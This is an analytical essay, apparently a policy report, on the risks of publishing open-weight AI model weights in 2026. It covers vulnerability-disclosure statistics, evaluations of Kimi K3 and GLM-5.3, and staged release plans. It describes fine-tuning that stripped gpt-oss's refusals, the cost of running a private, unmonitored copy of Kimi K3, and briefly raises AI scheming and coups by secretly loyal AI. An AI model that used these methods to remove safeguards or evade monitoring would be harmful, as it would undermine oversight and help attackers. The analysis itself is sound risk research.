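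The most important limit is that GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from November 2025 and February 2026, before the jump in April with Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match that jump. If the same lag applied, an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview would have appeared between early August and early November 2026.

Z.ai published GLM-5.3 on 28 August, inside that window and 143 days after Anthropic's announcement. Its ExploitBench scores showed that it was much better than GLM-5.2 at building attacks. AISI's study came too early to include GLM-5.3 or Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was due at the end of July. So the study is good evidence that open-weight models follow closed ones by months rather than years, but it can't establish the exact day the defenders' lead ended.

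### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity with Mythos Preview, according to the update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. The update gives no total for fixes to the flaws the partners found, but Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual.

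Open-source software is easier to track because Anthropic searched it directly and publishes running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
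| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The November date is almost seven months after the announcement, at the far end of AISI's range. By then, maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the reported flaws, and Anthropic had yet to report nearly 33,000 possible flaws. Another company's model with similar skills could presumably find many of those too.

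The situation is probably somewhat better than these numbers indicate. Maintainers can fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss the patch. More than 3,200 of the reports went out without an outside check, so some don't describe real flaws. Anthropic also prioritizes serious flaws. But the totals include flaws found by other Claude models, so some of the 629 patches did not result from giving defenders early access to Mythos Preview.

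In September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, compared Anthropic's published records and found more problems with the figures (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). The dashboard gave 421 patched flaws, but he could find only 202 in the detailed ledger. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers gave that rating to 51.3 percent. VulnCheck competes for attention in the same market, but anyone can repeat the comparison. It suggests that Anthropic's early counts of serious flaws were well above what maintainers would have accepted, at least where those counts relied on Claude's own ratings.

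There were too few people to check and fix the flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Between May and November, maintainers received about 21 new reports a day and fixed about three a day. The two-week average for patching also understates how long fixes take. When Anthropic gave that average, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, and the average can hardly include the 455 that had no patch yet.

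Companies that control their own code could fix flaws faster. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security product used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to businesses repairing their own software, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The head start therefore most helped organisations with large security teams, though many of them also rely on volunteer-maintained code.

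### Whether attacks increased

Attackers did not seem to gain much from the wave of discoveries in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found evidence of real attacks using 14 of 1,061 flaws that people had discovered with AI, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Joos (2026) noted in *AI finds plenty of security flaws* that Project Glasswing's discoveries had led to 126 published entries and one confirmed attack. The security company Recorded Future (2026) judged that most AI-enabled attacks in those months added to existing methods rather than replacing them.

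The speed of attacks is more worrying. Among flaws that attackers exploited, the median time from publication to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80. Nobody has shown that AI caused this, but the shorter gap leaves users less time to install a patch.

These figures don't show whether the restriction explains the lack of a disaster. They stop in June, before GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 had been in use for long, and probably before attackers had anything like Mythos Preview without safeguards. The head start may have worked, but the figures are equally consistent with attackers not needing better tools, since older methods still work well enough against organisations that don't update their software.

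### Whether the restriction was worth it

Keeping the weights private arguably made little difference, because even perfect security would have let Anthropic control only its own model. GPT-5.5 arrived in the same month and was not far behind, a rival had caught up on at least one test by July, and open-weight models were improving quickly. None of this required a leak from Anthropic. Distillation may have helped some of the followers, but Z.ai gave up on distilling hacking skills from Fable 5 because the model's safeguards spoiled the results.

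The best reply is that developing a capability and making it available without safeguards are different events. OpenAI could ban a customer who used GPT-5.6 Sol for attacks. Until someone published the weights of a similarly capable model, a criminal who didn't already have one had to get past a company's monitoring to use one. If GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model at Mythos Preview's level, defenders had 143 days before that happened. This was long enough for the flaw in the earlier example that closed on day 119, but not for the one that closed on day 179. If GLM-5.3 fell short of that level, defenders had longer. They would have had no time if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights on 7 April.

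This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but the time was useful only where somebody used it to fix software.

Another seven months at the May-to-November pace would produce about 680 more patches for open-source flaws, but the backlog is almost 4,500 reports. At launch, Anthropic committed $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Some partners used the credits to write patches as well as to find flaws, but paying more people to check reports and repair code would probably have protected more software than keeping the model restricted for longer.

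Anthropic's ability to revoke access was similarly limited. It could switch off Mythos 5 in an evening, which would have been extremely valuable if it had discovered a serious attack through its own service. But it could not switch off GPT-5.6 Sol, and after 28 August nobody could switch off GLM-5.3. The patches were harder to undo than the restriction, because once users had installed one, that flaw stayed closed whichever model an attacker used.

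## Kimi K3, gpt-oss and Inkling: what publishing weights settles at once

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model yet, and it came close to the best American models on many tests. Moonshot had announced the date in advance, and once the weights were public, it could not take them back. The release supports at least as well as any other since GPT-2 the idea that a model's spread has one irreversible moment.

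### A model close to the frontier

Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi K3 through an API since 16 July. The model has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion of them for any one token. It does this with a design called a mixture of experts, in which many of the layers contain 896 small networks, the experts, and use only 16 of them for each token. This greatly reduces the computation needed to run a very large model, but all the experts have to be readily available because the next token may use different ones.

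Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, compares the model with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on several dozen tests. The three scored within a point of one another on command-line tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Kimi K3 scored 43.5 percent without tools and Fable 5 scored 53.3 percent. Some of the comparisons probably overstate Kimi K3's relative strength. On a test of long programming tasks, Kimi K3 scored 42 percent and Fable 5 scored 35 percent, but Fable 5's safeguards had interrupted 35 percent of the tasks and passed them to a weaker model.

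Kimi K3 also did well in outside rankings, coming fourth in the world on a widely used index of general ability and becoming the first open model to lead a web development ranking, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

Anyone may download Kimi K3, but the licence restricts some businesses. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that a company selling access to hosted models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. Under the Kimi K2 licence a year earlier, large companies only had to display the model's name.

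### What the British and American testers found

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3's hacking ability while the model was available only through an API. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights came out.

In ExploitBench, a model gets 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, and earns points for each stage it completes towards a working attack. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The testers also used the 32-step simulated company network that AISI had used to test GLM-5.2. The table adds more exact ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

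| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws taken as far as code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network | None | 1 in 10 | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model at hacking, but far behind the leading models. The Decoder suggested that distillation from models with strong safeguards might explain why its hacking lagged behind its general ability.

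The single complete attack is harder to interpret. One success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. If the rate were 10 percent, 22 attempts would give a 90 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90), though on a real network the failed attempts might set off alarms.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so for an ordinary criminal using the public versions, Kimi K3's lag would have been smaller than the table shows.

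Stronger refusal training would have delayed some attackers, because fine-tuning a model as large as Kimi K3 takes a lot of hardware. But CAISI, writing about GLM-5.2, noted that people who run a model themselves can get around its safeguards.

The evaluation was preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the agencies ran only some of their cyber tests, and they based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. Kimi K3 led other open-weight models on that test for only 32 days, until Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

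### What changed on 27 July

Until 27 July, Moonshot could have retrained Kimi K3, turned customers away or called off the release. Afterwards it could still retrain the model and turn customers away on its own servers, but it had no control over copies on anyone else's. It could see how people used the model only when they used it through Moonshot's own service.

Moonshot's licence leaves one partial exception, because it forces large hosting companies to negotiate with Moonshot. Kapoor and colleagues suggested that developers could work with hosts on monitoring, and Moonshot could in principle make monitoring a condition of those agreements. This would usefully cover law-abiding companies with many customers, but not a criminal with a private copy.

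Most users would have noticed little difference that day. Seven companies were already offering Kimi K3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, and Willison recorded that most of them charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. People who had been using the API for eleven days could now choose between hosts, and Moonshot could no longer cut them off from all of them.

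Running a private copy was another matter. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work with 4-bit weights, so the minimum memory is:

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The actual download is 1.56 terabytes. The number format adds an 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to about 1.49 terabytes. The rest probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot kept at higher precision. Twenty 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100 processors could just hold the file. Servers usually contain eight processors, so a buyer would need three servers, with 24 processors in total. Solaiman and colleagues assumed a price of $25,000 per processor for Llama 3.1 405B. At that price, the processors alone would cost $600,000.

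Renting processors makes this barrier much lower. At $2 an hour each, 24 processors cost $48 an hour, or about $2,300 for a weekend. Companies that rent out general-purpose computers don't normally read what their customers type into a model. A criminal group with the skill to set up the model could therefore have had a private, unmonitored copy soon after the release.

Someone could try keeping the weights on a home computer's disk and loading the experts as needed. The 104 billion weights used for one token take up 52 gigabytes, and a fast consumer disk reads about 7 gigabytes a second, so each token could take around seven seconds. An answer of 500 tokens would take about an hour. Kimi K3 also generates reasoning before every answer, which could easily add several thousand tokens. Keeping the most frequently used parts in memory would speed this up, but not enough to make it practical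 for most purposes.

Volunteers can't shrink Kimi K3 as much as they shrank LLaMA, because Moonshot has already cut the weights from 16 bits to 4. Going down to 2 bits would still leave 700 gigabytes and would probably damage the answers more.

Smaller models did more to make this level of ability accessible. In November, Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, compared Kimi K3 with its own new 594-billion-weight model in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). The smaller model scored 72.1 percent on DeepSWE, a programming test, and Kimi K3 scored 68.5. DeepSeek's latest small model beat both, with 77 percent. Kimi K3 remained ahead on some other tests, including one of scientific work. These figures come from a competitor, but they suggest that some of what Kimi K3 could do in July needed about a fifth of the memory by November.

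Developers now also do work that once delayed the practical use of a released model. After the LLaMA torrent, people waited a week for llama.cpp. When Thinking Machines released its first open-weight model in July, it included a 4-bit version, and llama.cpp and other common programs could run the model on the first day, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. People with the hardware can therefore use a model sooner after publication than they could in 2023, which makes the date of publication more important.

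### How OpenAI attacked its own model

A developer that can't recall its model has to find out before release what others might turn it into. OpenAI tried to do this for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models it released in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

Developers had usually reported how often an open-weight model refused harmful requests. That rate describes only the published version, which attackers can modify. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, instead fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with expert staff, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

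They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero, while its general abilities stayed about the same. They then gave it a web browser and trained it on specialist biology questions. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 practice challenges that required breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program or decoding hidden data, and reserved professional-level challenges for the final test.

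The biology training worked better. The model improved on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. But it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, where it scored one point higher. It was still much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

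The cybersecurity training barely helped. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general problems such as using time poorly or giving up too early. It never completed a simulated network attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 percent of them. An attacker may be able to make that many attempts against a copy of a program on their own machine, but the attempts would be conspicuous on somebody else's network.

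OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before the release. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to what OpenAI calls High capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that attackers could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models. Another open-weight model already did about as well on most tests, so OpenAI went ahead.

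This is a much better test than counting refusals, but the result could be off in either direction. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models in the same way, so they may have overestimated what gpt-oss added. They also used fairly little training data and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. The margin in biology wasn't wide, since OpenAI was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

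I think the bigger difficulty is that the study estimates what an attacker could do with gpt-oss using the methods and budget of 2025. OpenAI can revise that estimate when better methods exist, but it can't withdraw the weights. GLM-5.3 showed that further training can add a lot to an existing base model. An attacker with a few million dollars may not be able to repeat that, but a state or a rival company might.

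### Inkling and the plan for slower releases

Thinking Machines faced the same decision in July 2026. Its chief executive, Mira Murati, had been at OpenAI when it withheld the full GPT-2, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) announced a model with 975 billion weights, 41 billion of them active for each token, on 15 July. The company published all the weights that day under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits almost any use.

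Two weeks later, Thinking Machines explained its reasoning in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Inkling was not among the most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether publishing it would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It called a finding of no material added risk "important but not sufficient". A model that provides no new knowledge can still make existing knowledge easier to use, so the company also considered Inkling's ability to handle images and sound and how easily people could customise it.

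Thinking Machines tested Inkling in 17 languages for dangerous knowledge, compliance with harmful requests and harmful use of images and audio. Four outside organisations also had early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. Like OpenAI, Thinking Machines fine-tuned its model to find out how dangerous it could become. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

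For more capable models, Thinking Machines proposed widening access in stages. It could begin with a monitored API, then let customers fine-tune the model on its servers, and give vetted defenders access so they can prepare. At each step it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. The company pointed out that a model it holds back may become safer to release later, once defences have improved, which is a good reason to wait in doubtful cases.

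Inkling 2 Small was the first test of the plan. On 5 November, Thinking Machines made the model available through Tinker, its fine-tuning service, but kept the weights private. Customers could train their own versions but could not download them. The company intended to publish the weights the following week, once outside safety tests were complete. Artificial Analysis expected the model to become the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China (*Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small*, 2026).

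A week is enough time to finish planned tests and catch an obvious fault, but much too short to learn how people will misuse a model. Misuse usually takes months to become visible, if it ever does. Thinking Machines had also let programmers try early versions under a different name, so the trial was somewhat longer. But when a company announces a release for next week, its customers and investors start to expect it, and a worrying result then has to be quite serious to cause a delay. The stages will be more useful if the company also says what result would stop the release.

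### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied partly on marginal risk when they asked what their releases would add to existing models. Kapoor and colleagues had proposed a way to assess it in 2024:

1. Name the threat and the people who would carry it out.
2. Work out how large the risk is without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
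5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

When they applied this to seven studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. They tentatively judged that open-weight models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws but considerable risk from sexual deepfakes. The judgement about deepfakes has held up well. The judgement about software flaws concerned the models of early 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers.

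The test can go wrong when developers use it one after another. Let Rₖ be the risk after the k-th release, and suppose that a release is acceptable if it adds no more than a small amount, ε:

Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁ ≤ ε

After n acceptable releases, the total increase Rₙ − R₀ can be as large as nε. Suppose public models score 40 on a test of dangerous ability, experts consider 70 unacceptable, and each release is allowed to add up to 3 points. Ten releases can then raise the score from 40 to 70 without anyone breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warned of this in their own field and recommended that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

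The choice of baseline can also decide the answer. GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score of 54.4 percent looks very different depending on the comparison:

| GLM-5.3 compared with | Their score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, its open-weight predecessor | 24.4% | 30.0 points higher |
| Kimi K3, the best open-weight model a month earlier | 32.2% | 22.2 points higher |
| Leading US closed models in July, without safeguards | 76.2% | 21.8 points lower |

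Even the order in which developers publish matters. A model with the same hacking ability as Kimi K3 would have raised the best open-weight score by 7.8 points if a company had published it on 26 July, but would have added nothing two days later. A developer can therefore do better on the test by letting a rival go first, and once one careless company has published a dangerous model, similar releases look harmless.

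The best defence of marginal risk is that it isolates the harm a release would cause. If attackers already have an equally good model, withholding another one prevents very little harm and denies its benefits to everyone else. Without a baseline, people can also blame a model for giving out information that anyone could find in a library. And each developer controls only its own release, so it seems odd to hold it responsible for other companies' releases as well.

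Defences can improve between releases too. Suppose each release adds 3 points of risk and improving defences remove 10 points a year. The defences keep up with three releases a year, but with six, the risk grows by 8 points a year even though no single release has become more dangerous. The total risk therefore depends on how often models are released as well as how much risk each one adds, and testing one model at a time doesn't measure the rate of releases.

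The most obvious remedy is to add a fixed limit. OpenAI's two questions for gpt-oss do this, because its threshold for High capability doesn't change when competitors release better models. A regulator could also compare every new model with those available on a fixed date, such as the start of the previous year, so that small additions remain visible. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* would have developers specify the imagined attacker before testing, including the attacker's skills, knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would make companies' results easier to compare, because at present they rarely share a baseline.

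Another approach is to make the model less useful for causing harm. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits for work on open-weight models, including attempts to improve defensive skills much more than offensive ones. OpenAI had a discouraging early result when it roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. More thorough filtering may work better.

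A fixed limit works well only if nearly every capable developer respects it, including those in China. Once one company has published a model above the limit, stopping the next company achieves much less, because its model would add little to what is already public. The marginal test would allow that model for the same reason.

### The July dispute over Chinese models

Within days of Kimi K3's release, the Trump administration was considering measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs that it accused of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Some officials were also reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

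Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face, urged Washington on 24 July not to restrict open weights. Their letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), accepts that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". The signatories nevertheless argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outside researchers can find faults in open models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also wanted policymakers to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying. Google and OpenAI signed the following weekend, but Anthropic did not.

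David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement on 27 July, the day Moonshot published the weights. Anthropic denied ever advocating a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Amodei argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

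Amodei was more worried that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models and use them for repression or military superiority. That danger would be the same whether or not the government published the weights. He therefore asked for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory pre-release safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

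Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and many of the other signatories build on open weights or host them. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Kimi K3 was a cheaper competitor. These interests are a reason to check the arguments, but they don't show which are right.

Amodei has the better argument about the ban. The ban could not have removed copies from attackers' computers, though it could have served the separate aim of reducing American companies' dependence on Chinese developers. The disagreement about defenders is less one-sided. Hugging Face needed GLM-5.2 to analyse an attack when closed models refused to help, which supports the letter. But the signatories' argument is strongest where defenders can act on what they learn, and Amodei pointed out that in biology this could take years. An attacker might be able to turn a virus into a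 weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine is slow even in the best case. A single answer for all open-weight models would therefore be a mistake.

Mandatory testing is the most promising proposal for addressing misuse, and it is much less drastic than a ban. Amodei did not specify what result should block a release, though, and he acknowledged that the tests would have to be global and include China. AISI and CAISI had already shown that outsiders can test a model after it appears on an API and before its weights are published. But they had no power to delay the release, so defenders got only four days' notice of what Kimi K3 could do.

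## Whether a gradual process can still have a point of no return

The July dispute over Chinese models was partly about which of two dangers deserves more caution. One is that a developer cannot take back a capable model's weights after publishing them. The other is entrenched control. If developers keep such models closed, a few companies and governments may gain power over AI and protect it so well that nobody can take it from them later.

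People often choose between these dangers by comparing how fast they happen. Some argue that release needs more caution because it is sudden and final, while control builds up slowly and people can resist it along the way. Others reply that everyone can see a release and governments can regulate it, while slow entrenchment may go unnoticed until it is too late.

### Who holds each view

Both arguments are easier to find in part than in full. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) come close to making the full case for more caution about release. They warned that release has no "undo" function and that some future models would be too risky to publish, at least initially. They accepted that open models spread control over AI more widely, but thought developers could do this in less risky ways, such as involving more people in decisions about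 AI. This advice makes sense only if no small group locks in its control before those alternatives start working. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* similarly allows open weights for less capable models, partly to reduce dependence on a few providers, but rules them out for the most capable.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence without anyone seizing power. Companies replace workers with AI because their competitors do. Governments then collect more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages, which gives them less reason to listen to citizens. The companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. People could easily miss what was happening, because the economy might be booming and elections might continue throughout. *AI Researchers Must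 Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same worry about armed forces, where small losses of human control might go unnoticed until officers had already given up their authority.

These papers support the claim that entrenchment can be slow and hard to see, but they are about institutions, not model releases. The claim that governments and developers can manage a release comes from other sources, such as Amodei's call for mandatory tests and Thinking Machines' plan for releasing models in stages. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that power will pass to AI systems themselves, which is different from a few people keeping it.

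Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group could use AI to seize power once AI surpasses top human experts in skills such as weapons development and strategic planning. Forethought, which published their work, lists three risk factors: AI workers loyal only to a leader, AI with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and exclusive access to the most dangerous abilities. The preparations might take years, but the seizure would be as sudden as any release. Control can therefore become entrenched too quickly for people to resist.

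Both arguments also treat release as a discrete event. They assume a last moment when a developer can still decide against release, and a moment when a government can step in to regulate it. Neither the developer nor the government had such a moment when Chinese labs were gradually distilling Claude.

The main objection to both arguments is that a gradual process can still contain an irreversible step. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes small disruptions that weaken a society until one critical event triggers a catastrophe. If control over AI builds up this way, its slowness is no reason to be less concerned. Similarly, the fact that a model spread in many steps does not show that its spread is reversible.

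### How soon copies become permanent

Copies of a file spread gradually, since people download it one at a time. Suppose a developer asks all n holders of a model to delete it, and each does so with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that every copy disappears is 0.99ⁿ. The table also gives the chance when each holder deletes with probability 0.9999.

| Holders | All copies gone, at 99% each | All copies gone, at 99.99% each |
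|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% |
| 100,000 | Practically zero | 0.005% |

Even if each person who has the file is almost certain to cooperate with a recall, the recall will probably fail once enough people have it, because a single refusal leaves a copy in circulation. Making each holder a hundred times less likely to refuse only allows about a hundred times as many holders for the same risk of failure.

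No single download makes recall impossible. If each holder independently has a 99 percent chance of giving up their copy, the chance of recalling every copy falls below half at the 69th holder, but that holder lowers the chance by the same proportion as every other. A point of no return can therefore be real without having a precise location, because its location depends on how small a chance of recall one considers hopeless.

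A popular model reaches the point of no return quickly. Even if only one in a hundred of gpt-oss-120b's 3 million monthly downloads created a new holder, the model would gain 1,000 holders in about a day.

Assuming that holders act independently can make a model seem harder or easier to withdraw than it is. A hosting company can remove a model for thousands of customers with one decision, so the number of separate holders may be much smaller than the number of users. But anyone who keeps a copy can upload it again and undo everyone else's deletions, and the people most likely to keep one include those the developer most wants to stop.

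A recall that misses some copies can still be useful. If 990 of 1,000 holders delete their copies and the other ten are hobbyists who never share the file, the developer has removed most of the practical risk. Civitai's ban on models of real people was probably a partial success of this kind.

### Permanent copies and permanent effects

GPT-2 will probably remain available for as long as people keep computers, but its continued availability hardly matters. A permanent copy means only that somebody could still use the model, and whether the model's effects are permanent depends on what else changes.

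A released model does not become harmless simply because it becomes obsolete. It can lose importance because defences have improved enough to counter it or because attackers have something better, and only better defences make anyone safer. If a more dangerous open-weight model replaces GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3 will add little further risk, but the overall danger will have grown.

A copy of a released model stays dangerous for as long as the most harm a skilled person could do with it exceeds the harm that society's defences can prevent. That potential harm can rise a little after release as people find better ways to fine-tune the model or connect it to tools, but the main question is whether the defences ever catch up. Seger and colleagues similarly wrote that a model too risky to publish now may become safe to publish later.

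In software, R can catch up, though not automatically. Developers sometimes publish the code that fixes a flaw before the updated program reaches users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for Firefox into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Each new fix opens a gap that lasts until users install the update. A copy of GLM-5.3 from August 2026 could therefore remain useful to attackers for years if developers kept working the same way. Developers can change this by shipping fixes faster or publishing the code later, and they already face strong pressure to do so. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reported in July that organisations may have only hours to install some patches, in a month when Microsoft fixed more than 600 flaws.

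Early verdicts on a release are also unreliable because its effects take time to appear. About a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. A wave of disclosures of critical flaws followed in October, along with news of a suspected theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

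Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely kept to the original view but was nervous about it. Lambert still expected open-weight models to speed up attacks rather than cause a sudden jump in risk, and noted that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. To use the Firefox flaw, for example, an attacker also has to get people to visit a malicious website. October's disclosures are weak evidence against Lambert's view, since they may largely reflect defenders finding flaws and don't show which model found what. But two months was too short to settle the question.

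In biology, R may stay behind for much longer. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, argues that later progress may not undo dangers that developers have already released, because some biological abilities will be just as deadly in 2035 as they are today. The post is short and its examples are mostly guesses, but this argument fits Amodei's point that biological defences can take years. Better screening of DNA orders and faster vaccine production could still reduce the danger, so it need not be permanent.

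Even a temporary danger can do permanent harm, so how long R takes to catch up matters as much as whether it does. If defences against an engineered virus take five years to develop, they come too late for people who die in the second year.

### What people can still do after a release

In their November 2026 framework for Concordia AI and Z.ai, Tse and colleagues call release one-directional but recommend doing it in stages. These positions are consistent because the stages come before the public download. Developers sort a model into a green, yellow or red zone by its risk. They can publish a green model, restrict or stage access to a yellow one, and suspend the release of a red one. If they move a model into the red zone after publishing it, they can no longer suspend its release and have to rely on hosting sites, other companies and society's defences.

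Hosting platforms are the most convenient place to act. Tse and colleagues suggest that platforms could check who their users are and monitor how they use the models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also argues that policymakers should recognise that the companies providing access to models are often well placed to act.

Companies that rent out computers could also stop some people from running private copies, which hosting platforms can't remove. Most attackers would need to rent processors to run a model as large as Kimi K3, and the rental company could ask for identification first. This check would work less well each year, because smaller models keep catching up with large ones. Once a model with the same abilities fits on a home computer, attackers won't need to rent processors to run it.

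Export rules have a similar limit, because a rule against exporting a file that is already public would achieve very little. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of published weights but argues that export controls can still work, though "only at the right chokepoints". The most obvious chokepoint is computing power, because a country can't copy chips the way it copies a file. According to Just Security, the Biden administration's export rule on weights covered only closed models. Critics of wider controls, writing in the same publication, expect them to be porous.

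The US order of 12 June against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered only one company's models. According to Lawfare, it was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that anyone in any country could run it. GLM-5.2 was weaker than competing models, but no US order could switch it off.

An article in Tech Policy Press argues that mandatory safety reviews will be ineffective unless governments also ban the models that fail them. It quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that people share published weights around the world in minutes and that a US ban would stop only legitimate users. The objection is right about models that are already public, but it is much weaker against a ban that applies before publication. Such a ban would only have to stop a handful of developers, though every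 country with a capable developer would need to enforce it.

Provenance tools help people trace models and their outputs. Researchers can sometimes identify a derivative's base model by comparing the weights, even if the uploader didn't name it. Developers can also hide a mark in the weights or the output. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that people can defeat these methods with some effort. The tools can help an investigator after an attack or help a hosting site find renamed copies, but they don't prevent anyone from running a model.

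Before release, a developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, a safeguard that stays with every copy. The model never learns the material, so a later user can't restore it just by removing refusals. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences. It fails if the user gives the model the missing information, for example through a search tool.

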